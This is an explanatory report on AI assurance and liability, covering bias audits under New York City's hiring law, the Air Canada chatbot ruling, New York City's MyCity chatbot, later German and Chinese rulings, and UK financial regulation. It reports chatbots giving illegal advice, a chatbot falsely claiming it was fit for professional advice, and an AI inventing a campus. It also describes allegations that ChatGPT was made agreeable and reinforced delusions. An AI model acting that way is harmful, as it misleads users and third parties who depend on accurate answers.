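The duty to explain the calculation is useful because a supplier can get very different rates from the same errors. Suppose a tool writes 1,000 summaries, each containing 50 statements. Reviewers find 20 false statements, all in different summaries. Four of the false statements could change a patient's treatment, and doctors notice and correct three of those four.

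| What the supplier counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a false statement | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
| Summaries with a dangerous false statement | 4 / 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Statements that are dangerously false | 4 / 50,000 | 0.008% |
| Dangerously false statements that doctors miss | 1 / 50,000 | 0.002% |

The highest rate is a thousand times the lowest, and all four are correct. A hospital deciding whether doctors must read every summary needs one of the first two. The last rate depends partly on how carefully doctors check the summaries, so it would rise if the hospital relied on it and told them to stop checking. None of the four rates includes omissions, such as a missing allergy.

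Under the 3/*n* rule, a tester would need to check about 300,000 independent cases and find no severe errors to support the figure Pieces advertised. A buyer who sees such a figure should ask how many cases the supplier checked, whether a person or a model checked them, and who judged the severity of the errors.

### Standards with insurance attached

In a newer market, companies are trying to back assurances with insurance. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability and harm to society. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it requires repeated technical tests of the product, at least every quarter. The company intends insurers to use the results to decide whether to cover an agent and at what price.

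An insurer loses money if it relies on a worthless certificate, so it has a reason to care about accuracy that a certifier paid by the client may lack. But an insurer cares about harms that lead to claims. An applicant who never learns that software marked her down will not file a claim, so insurers could price a biased hiring tool as a fairly safe product.

Buyers also need to check whether their existing insurance covers harm their chatbots cause. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. If an insurer adopts them, its ordinary policies may no longer cover such harm. Specialist cover is available, but the terms can be narrow. Armilla, another start-up, launched a policy through the Lloyd's market in 2025 that covers claims over an AI tool's mistakes if the tool has performed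 worse than initially expected. It might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but might not if both sides had known from the start that it was 85% accurate.

### When the tested company pays the tester

Workday hired the firms that assessed it, which is normal in auditing and doesn't make the findings wrong. But an assessor who disappoints a client may lose the next contract, and the client can usually decide which results to publish. In Workday's announcement, Schellman's practice leader called his firm Workday's "trusted partner" and said the company "continues to set the standard for responsible AI". He may sincerely believe this, but a buyer might still prefer a certifier that did not appear in its client's publicity.

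In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, published in September 2025, the British government considered three ways to improve the quality of this market: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms. It favoured starting with the professionals, because the standards needed for the other two were still immature. It planned an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a consortium to draw up a code of ethics and describe the skills assessors need. It also recognised that assessors often cannot get the information they need from the companies they examine.

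Accreditation and professional registration should keep out incompetent assessors, and a code of ethics gives honest ones some support against a demanding client, but none of these changes how assessors are paid. A stronger remedy is to have somebody else choose the auditor, and another field offers good evidence for it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally hired their own environmental auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent others to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions.

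An AI regulator or a group of large buyers could copy most of this, with suppliers paying into the fund. Repeating the measurements would be harder than in Gujarat, where an inspector could go back to the same chimney. A second auditor of a hiring tool would need the same version of the software and the same applications, so the supplier would have to keep the old version and employers would have to release the data.

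## New York City's hiring law: mandatory bias audits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and has enforced it since 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software. Under the law, an employer in the city that screens applicants with software like Workday's may have to publish some bias-testing results every year, whereas Workday was able to keep its bias-testing data from the people suing it.

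The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

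### Which tools the law covers

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined the key terms in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law covers a tool only if it uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. It also applies only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

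The definitions do not mention language models, but they are broad enough to include many uses of them.

| What the language model does | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Grades CVs from A to D, and only the As get interviews | Yes, because the employer relies on the grade alone |
| Gives the same grades, but recruiters put more weight on experience | No, unless they use the grade to overrule another conclusion |
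| Transcribes or translates an interview | No, the rule excludes this |
| Summarises each CV in a paragraph, without a grade or recommendation | Probably not, though a summary can sway a recruiter just as much |

An employer might also argue that developers trained a general-purpose model to predict text, not to predict which candidates will do well. That argument seems weak once the employer has instructed the model to grade candidates.

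The first two rows could describe the same software, so an audit may protect an applicant at one company but not at another. This depends on how much weight recruiters give the grade, which outsiders cannot see. A company may sincerely describe the grade as one factor among several while its busy recruiters read only the applications at the top of the list.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's. If 60 of 200 women and 100 of 250 men advance, the rates are 30% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is

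0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

This is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. That rule is a guideline, not the legal test for discrimination. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". Unlike a test that changes only one attribute, the ratio cannot separate bias from real differences between applicants.

The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The law leaves out age and disability, so an audit would not have tested the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday*.

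For a tool that scores people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so this can miss a gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The shares are equal, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, then 15% of the men and 5% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.33.

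### Small groups, missing answers and pooled data

The same ratio can be fairly solid evidence or almost none, depending on how many people it describes.

| Women advancing | Men advancing | Impact ratio | If one more woman advanced | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 | 100 of 250 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.58 to 0.97 |
| 6 of 20 | 10 of 25 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.33 to 1.7 |

In the smaller company, one decision moves the tool from below the guideline to well above it. The city's own example audit has the same problem. Seven of its 17 Native American women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90.

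To avoid such erratic figures, auditors may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, although they must still publish the group's size and selection rate. This is statistically reasonable, but it repeatedly leaves out the same groups. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

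Missing answers are a bigger problem, because many applicants decline to state their sex or race. Suppose another 50 people applied in the larger example without stating their sex. The published ratio would still be 0.75. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's true rate would be 60 of 250, or 24%, and the true ratio would be 0.60. If all 50 women advanced instead, the women's rate would be 44%, higher than the men's.

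Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning in *Auditing the Audits* to the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 83% of them, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. When an audit reported how many applicants had missing data, the researchers assigned all of those applicants to each group in turn. Under this assumption, which they acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure was 28%.

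The law requires employers to publish how many applicants fall into the unknown category, but not how many of them advanced. Employers already have the second number, and publishing it would help. If 10 of the 50 applicants of unknown sex had advanced, the women's ratio would be between 0.59 and 0.97 regardless of which of the 50 were women. Readers would then know that women advanced at a lower rate than men, though not the exact size of the gap.

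Employers that use the same tool may also pool their data for a shared audit, which can hide a poor result at one of them. Suppose ten companies each have 100 male and 100 female applicants, and each advances 40 of the men. Nine also advance 40 women, but the tenth, which has set the tool up differently, advances 24. The tenth company's ratio is 0.60, but the pooled ratio is 0.96, and all ten may post the pooled figure. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained.

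An auditor may use invented test data if there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit. About 16% of audit reports relied on such data. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, so the audit could not show how the tool treats real people.

### Publication without a pass mark

Local Law 144 requires an employer to publish its impact ratios, but sets no minimum. The city's second example audit, of a tool that scores "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could post that result and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

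An employer with a bad ratio might be breaking ordinary discrimination law, which still applies. Posting the ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, while posting nothing risks only the city's fines, so such an employer has an incentive not to post.

If publishing a ratio of 0.60 raises the chance of a $3 million claim by one percentage point, publication costs the company $30,000 on average. If each day counts as one violation, the city can fine a company that doesn't publish at most $547,500 a year. With a 1% chance of a fine, not publishing costs less than $5,500 on average. The city would have to fine more than about one offender in 18 to make publication cheaper. The law does not specify whether a violation is one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, so the real maximum is unclear.

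### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested what a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers took most of the employers from a list of firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates. They checked what the students found, then emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

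| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students did not submit applications, so they could not have seen any notices sent by mail or email.

The 95% of employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might give its output too little weight to be covered, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because people outside the company cannot tell which explanation applies, so a missing audit is not evidence of either compliance or violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another company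 in the study posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

Of the 386 impact ratios that employers posted, only nine were below the guideline of 0.8. But when Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people working under the law for *Auditing Work*, some from the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several audit firms also reported clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. These accounts are testimony rather than measurement, but they fit employers' incentive to withhold poor results, and they suggest that the published ratios make the market as a whole look better than it is.

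Gerchick and colleagues studied a later, larger collection of audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The two results conflict less than they seem to because each audit reports many ratios. If 2% of ratios were low and each audit contained 20 independent ratios, a third of audits would include at least one low ratio. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, so a law that required comparisons only by sex would not have revealed them.

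The same researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They could find 2024 follow-ups to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit each year as long as the employer uses the tool.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

The city relies on complaints to enforce the law. An applicant cannot easily complain about a missing audit without knowing that the employer used a tool, or how much weight it gave the result. Applicants who do complain may not get through. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the Comptroller's auditors rang the city's helpline with test questions about hiring tools, operators misdirected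 75% of the calls, which never reached the department.

The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations. These are unproven, and some may concern the same company, but the gap most likely reflects the quality of the checking. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

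The department accepted most of the recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures, and, where appropriate, interview employers or ask them to demonstrate their tools. The demonstrations could matter most, because they might show how much weight recruiters give the score. Checking posted audits more carefully will not identify employers that haven't posted one.

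As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. Enforcement has become more likely since. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and it has more money, more staff and a division for data analysis, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). In November the law firm advised companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. But the department is also pursuing hidden fees, subscriptions and personalised prices, so it may not turn to hiring tools until later.

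The New York City Council has also ordered research into how such tools affect employees, in *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026). Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law, by contrast, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of its use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

### Who pays the auditor and who holds the data

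The employer is responsible for getting the audit. A city can regulate employers within its borders more easily than software firms elsewhere. But the employer usually rents the tool from a supplier, which holds the program and often much of the data, so the employer may have to commission an audit of something that neither it nor its auditor can fully inspect. The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed described serious difficulty getting the data they felt they needed.

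Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules do not specify how auditors should get access to the software, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. An audit may also exclude particular periods of data if the summary discloses the choice, so a company could leave out months with unfavorable results.

The auditor must not have helped develop the tool, and must not work for or have a financial stake in the employer or supplier. But the client still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that marked tools as having "passed" its standards even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. They found no published audit in which this firm had failed anyone.

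Even honest auditors calculated impact ratios differently. The city defines the ratio as a comparison with the most successful group, so it cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. Most of these auditors had apparently used a different group for comparison, sometimes after leaving out a small one.

### The case for a weak first law

Defenders of the law can argue that some government had to try this first. Eleven firms carried out the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, and later laws can draw on those firms' experience. Wright and colleagues, who strongly criticize the law's design, think the law has made some employers measure their results and ask whether they need the tools at all. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Because audits were published, outsiders could also discover the random scores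 and the impossible ratios.

This argument supports having passed the law more strongly than it supports leaving the law unchanged. Auditors who learn their trade by performing a narrow calculation for clients who choose them may come to defend that calculation. Industry lobbying contributed to the narrowness by helping shape the definition of covered tools, as Gerchick and colleagues note from earlier research. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that took part in the interviews with auditors, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust auditing system that made hiring fairer.

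A weak audit can also mislead people. When the law took effect, some journalists reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of bias. One supplier claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the published version omitted the number of applicants in each group.

The most useful change would be to stop letting employers decide whether the law covers their tools. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it, and collecting the audits in one public place. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit before using a tool. A missing audit would then suggest a violation, and the city could look for violations without waiting for complaints from people who have no way of knowing about them.

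Adding a minimum ratio is harder. Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law could set one, even if it were crude. But if a tool treated the sexes identically and advanced 40% of each on average, a company with 20 female applicants and 25 male ones would still see a ratio of women's to men's selection rates below 0.8 more than a quarter of the time. A minimum would need a large enough sample or a statistical test, and a rule for applicants who decline to state their sex or race. Otherwise it would penalise small employers for chance differences, and a large employer could pass because the applicants it treated worst had not stated their sex or race.

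## Air Canada's chatbot: liability under ordinary law

Someone who loses money because of a chatbot's bad advice may be able to recover it without a special law like New York City's. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied a rule about careless statements that is much older than chatbots.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices offered after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page on the airline's website stating that customers could not request the fare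 after travelling.

Moffatt bought tickets both ways and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund, though it later argued that it had provided a C$200 coupon as a goodwill gesture.

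### The defence and the award

Air Canada told the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

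Rivers found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation. That finding requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, the customer reasonably relied on it, and the customer lost money as a result. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 (C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees). The damages should have been C$670.88, but Rivers made two C$10 addition errors in the airline's favour, one in the total Moffatt had paid and one in what the outbound ticket should have cost.

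Air Canada's chatbot was probably a scripted system that gave answers staff had written in advance. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* reports that an airline spokesperson said the company had developed it before generative AI became available. The date of the conversation, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, fits that account. Some lawyers have assumed that the chatbot was a large language model, including in Forsters' *AI provides advice that is plane wrong; who is liable?* Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the decision doesn't depend on it.

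The principle that a company is responsible for what its computer does predates large language models. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, cites a 1972 American case in which a court held an insurance company to a policy that its computer had renewed. A language model is less predictable, but a company that uses one still chose to put it in front of customers.

### Reasonable care, and how to prove it

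The finding of carelessness is the least well-explained part of the decision. Negligence depends on what a company did to prevent an error, and a careful company can still make one. Rivers observed that the airline had not explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one against the other. The lack of an explanation is a good reason to think Moffatt was right to rely on the chatbot's answer, but it shows little about how the airline had prepared the chatbot. Sookman suggests that Air Canada might have defended itself by explaining how it had trained and tested the chatbot.

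Three parts of an ordinary risk assessment would have produced relevant evidence.

| Step | Record it leaves | How it could help the company | How it could hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests against current policy | Dated questions and answers, with the version of the policy used to mark them | Shows that staff checked this very subject | Shows a failed test that nobody acted on |
| A correction route | When staff learned of an error, who fixed it and when | Shows that the fault lasted days, not months | Shows a long delay |
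| Complaint records | How many customers reported the same answer | Shows that this was the first report | Shows that it was the fortieth |

For a scripted chatbot, the first step would have been very easy. Everyone who asked about claiming after a journey would presumably have got the same wrong answer, so one employee could have found the error by comparing that answer with the policy. If Air Canada had done no such check, a fuller account of its testing would only have weakened its defence. Because a language model's answers vary, a company using one would need to repeat such tests and write new ones whenever the policy changed.

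Air Canada's promise to update the chatbot did not help Moffatt, but it left a record that the airline knew about the error. If the same answer had misled somebody else a month later, the airline would have found it much harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

Air Canada also lost other points for lack of evidence. It relied on contract terms it did not submit, and it did not show what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of about C$380 each way. A tribunal is unlikely to give the benefit of the doubt to a company that tested its chatbot but kept no records.

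The decision leaves unclear how much good records would help a company. Suppose a shop tests its chatbot's refund answers 300 times without an error, then gives one customer a wrong answer that costs her $40. If the shop is liable only for carelessness, it may win, and the customer bears the loss. If it is responsible for everything on its website, as another passage in the decision suggests, it pays however well it tested. Liability for carelessness gives companies a reason to test and keep records, but those records might protect a company whose chatbot is still often wrong. If companies are liable for every error, they save money only by making fewer mistakes.

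### New York City's MyCity chatbot

Unlike Air Canada, which appears not to have relied on any disclaimer, New York City relied on them heavily. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* describes a chatbot the city announced in October 2023, built on Microsoft's AI service, that would give business owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages.

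Journalists from two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, asked New York City's chatbot about the law and published its answers in March 2024. The chatbot failed to give the correct minimum wage. It also said that employers could take a share of workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. The first two were illegal in the city, and the third was legal only in rare circumstances.

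Earlier that month Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had mentioned the Air Canada case at a public panel and said, "That can't happen to government." He probably meant that the city must not allow it, since he added that government could not risk losing people's trust even once.

New York City left its chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems, and the city rewrote the warnings, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city had previously warned that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". It now more prominently called the chatbot a beta product, told users to double-check its answers, and warned them not to treat those answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes.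 Testers can easily check for this contradiction by asking the application what people may use it for.

A disclaimer might help a deployer in court, because it makes it harder for customers to argue that they reasonably relied on an answer after the company told them not to. But it doesn't make the answer correct, and a café owner who has to check every reply against the city's website could use the website instead.

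The worst of these errors would also have harmed people who never used the chatbot. If an employer had followed its advice about tips, the employer would have gained at the waiters' expense. The law of negligent misrepresentation mainly protects the person who relied on the statement, here the employer. The waiters would have had a claim against their employer, but probably a much weaker one against the city.

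Nearly two years later, the city's Comptroller, its elected financial watchdog, found that the chatbot was still unreliable. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes how the chatbot declined to answer a question about rubbish disposal, then answered it in detail when auditors repeated it word for word. The chatbot gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but replied fully when auditors put the words in a more usual order. Testing the same questions in fluent and halting English would reveal this kind of unequal service to people with limited English.

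The technology office replied that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate and that negative feedback came to about 2.25% of responses. Both figures depend on the denominator. The office had calculated accuracy using only the questions it had recorded. When the auditors used all the questions people asked, weekly accuracy in August 2025 fell to between 84.8% and 92.7%. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August, and 70 people left a rating, of which 50 were negative. Fifty is about 2% of the questions but 71% of the ratings. The auditors were right that users who leave no rating aren't necessarily satisfied, but people who do leave one are more likely to be annoyed, so 71% is no better as an error rate. A random sample of answers, marked by someone who knows city rules, would have shown how often the chatbot was wrong.

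The auditors recommended red-teaming. The office said it already did this and produced a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it would save money in a budget with a $12 billion gap. He said it had cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A member of the mayor's transition team had suggested the cut after reading the newsrooms' reporting. The chatbot's errors had been known for two years, but the city removed it only because of press coverage and the budget shortfall.

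### Later rulings in Germany and China

German courts have since reached conclusions similar to Rivers's about systems that do use AI. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a chain of beauty clinics whose website chatbot had described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither doctor held that title (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*). According to DLA Piper (2026), the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, whatever data the chatbot had used, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party.

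A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, brought the case under the law against unfair competition, so no misled patient had to come forward. The clinic had to pay the association only €260 plus interest and the costs of the case, but the court also ordered it to stop making the claims. If it disobeys, its managing directors could face up to two years' detention in total. The ruling was not final in the summer of 2026, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

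Two other German rulings concern false statements about third parties. A Hamburg court held the operator of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, liable for a false claim that an association received government funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). In May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held that AI-written overviews on a search engine are the operator's own content, so the operator cannot use the protections that European law gives to companies that merely host or index what others write.

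The Hangzhou Internet Court in China was more lenient in a January 2026 ruling. An AI system had invented a university campus and repeatedly said that it existed. When the user, Liang, produced evidence that it did not, the system offered to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost. The court held that an AI has no legal standing of its own, Sixth Tone reports, and Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* explains that the system's promise did not count as the company's. Chinese courts consider whether the company was at fault, and they are stricter about illegal content than about accuracy.

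These rulings can be reconciled. Air Canada and the clinic deployed chatbots to answer questions about their own fares and doctors, and customers could expect the companies to know the answers. Liang asked about a university that the chatbot's company did not run, and he had already found out that the campus did not exist. A shop should therefore expect a court to treat its chatbot's statements about refunds like those of Air Canada's chatbot.

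As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision. Courts also have not settled who should pay when the fault lies in a supplier's model, although *Mobley v. Workday* may clarify this for hiring software.

### American regulators and consumer law

Moffatt had a screenshot but could not see how Air Canada had tested its chatbot, whereas a regulator can demand a company's files. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American law against unfair or deceptive business practices, sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson confirmed that they concern possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

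*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC could compare a company's safety claims with the company's own incident records and challenge the claims as deceptive, much as Texas challenged the error rate that Pieces Technologies advertised. This would make voluntary statements of principle enforceable, though it might also lead companies to promise less.

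On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Anthropic also expected disproportionate government scrutiny to continue. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law, and its choice of targets may partly reflect the administration's priorities.

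Eight states sued OpenAI under similar laws on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls and protections for younger users. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The sums in such cases can be far larger than Moffatt's. Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

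### How much small claims deter

Ordinary liability makes at least one common principle, accuracy, a legal duty without new legislation. But it applies only after the harm, and a small award may change little. If the shop wrongly refuses refunds to 2,000 customers a month, it keeps $80,000 that it owes them. If each successful claim cost it $812, the figure in Moffatt's case, about 99 of those customers, or one in 20, would have to sue and win every month before the errors stopped being profitable. If staff time and bad publicity raised the cost to $4,000 a claim, the figure would be one in 100. Few people would take a company to a tribunal over $40, and the shop could quietly pay those who tried.

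Customers must also discover the error. Moffatt did so when the airline refused a refund that the chatbot had promised. A customer whom the chatbot wrongly tells that she has no right to a refund will probably never apply, and so never learn of the mistake. Companies therefore face more claims over false promises than over false refusals. A company that wanted only to avoid such claims could make its chatbot less likely to promise anything, which would reduce its legal risk but leave more customers without money they were owed. The company could find those customers by monitoring its chats, but if it worries only about small claims, it has little reason to look.

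Consumer associations and state attorneys general can overcome part of this problem, because they do not need each victim to notice the error or pay for a lawyer. They can also test a public chatbot by asking it questions, as the journalists in New York did, but they cannot test an assistant this way if only a company's staff can use it, even if its answers determine what customers receive.

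## The UK Financial Conduct Authority: existing duties and supervised testing

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how British banks, insurers, lenders and investment firms treat their customers. Its power to inspect these companies lets it examine applications that the public never sees. It can demand a bank's test results and chat logs, or make the bank pay for an independent expert's review, without waiting for a complaint.

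The FCA has no rules written specifically for AI and does not plan any. Pinsent Masons' *No bespoke rules for AI, FCA re-emphasises* quotes the FCA's description of itself as "technology-agnostic, principles-based and outcomes-focused". A bank therefore owes a customer the same duties whether a clerk, a scripted program or a language model answers her question. The EU, by contrast, has written rules specifically for AI in its AI Act.

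The FCA says its existing rules cover the five AI principles that the British government announced in 2023. Latham & Watkins' *The AI Revolution* (2026) lists which rules cover which principles. For example, fairness falls mainly under the Consumer Duty and the guidance on vulnerable customers, and contestability under the rules on handling complaints.

### What the Consumer Duty asks of a chatbot

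Since July 2023, the Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, who are mostly members of the public. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover products, price, customer understanding and customer support. The table shows how the most relevant parts apply to a bank's chatbot.

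| Part of the Duty | What it might require of the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Good faith | It does not steer customers towards a loan because the bank earns more from it |
| Foreseeable harm | The bank tests for mistakes it could expect, such as wrong advice about a missed payment |
| Understanding | Customers can act correctly on its answers, which the bank checks by asking some of them |
| Support | Customers can reach a person, and can complain or close an account without a struggle |

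WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) concludes that firms should test AI outputs for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm wherever AI affects customer service or communications. It also advises them to document the tests and any fixes, because the FCA expects evidence.

*FCA Board Focuses on AI*, by Davis, Maclean and colleagues, reports that when the Duty was new, the FCA's board asked how a firm could "foresee harm" from AI. Under the FCA's guidance, this depends on what the firm knew or could reasonably have been expected to know, so the range of foreseeable harms keeps growing. After the failures of Air Canada's chatbot and New York City's business chatbot, a bank could hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen its own chatbot inventing a policy.

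The Duty also affects the choice of pass mark. Firms often compare an application with the staff who previously did the work, but comparing overall results can mislead. For example, a bank might receive 100,000 questions a month, 5,000 of them from people in financial difficulty.

| | Wrong answers to other customers (95,000 questions) | Wrong answers to people in difficulty (5,000 questions) | Correct overall |
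|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 5,700 (6%) | 400 (8%) | 93.9% |
| Chatbot | 2,850 (3%) | 1,000 (20%) | 96.2% |

The chatbot makes far fewer mistakes than the staff overall, but it makes 600 more among customers in difficulty, whom mistakes hurt most. Under the Duty, firms have to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others, so the bank could not rely on the overall figure. It could send customers in difficulty to staff and let the chatbot answer everybody else.

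### The senior manager who answers for it

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named individuals accountable for parts of a firm's business. The firm gives the regulator a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can fine or ban that manager, provided it can show they did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach. The person a company makes responsible under ISO/IEC 42001 does not face these penalties.

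The regime has no separate role for AI. At a bank, different executives may answer for technology, risk and customer service, and a chatbot involves all three areas. The bank has to decide in advance which executive approves the chatbot's release and can switch it off.

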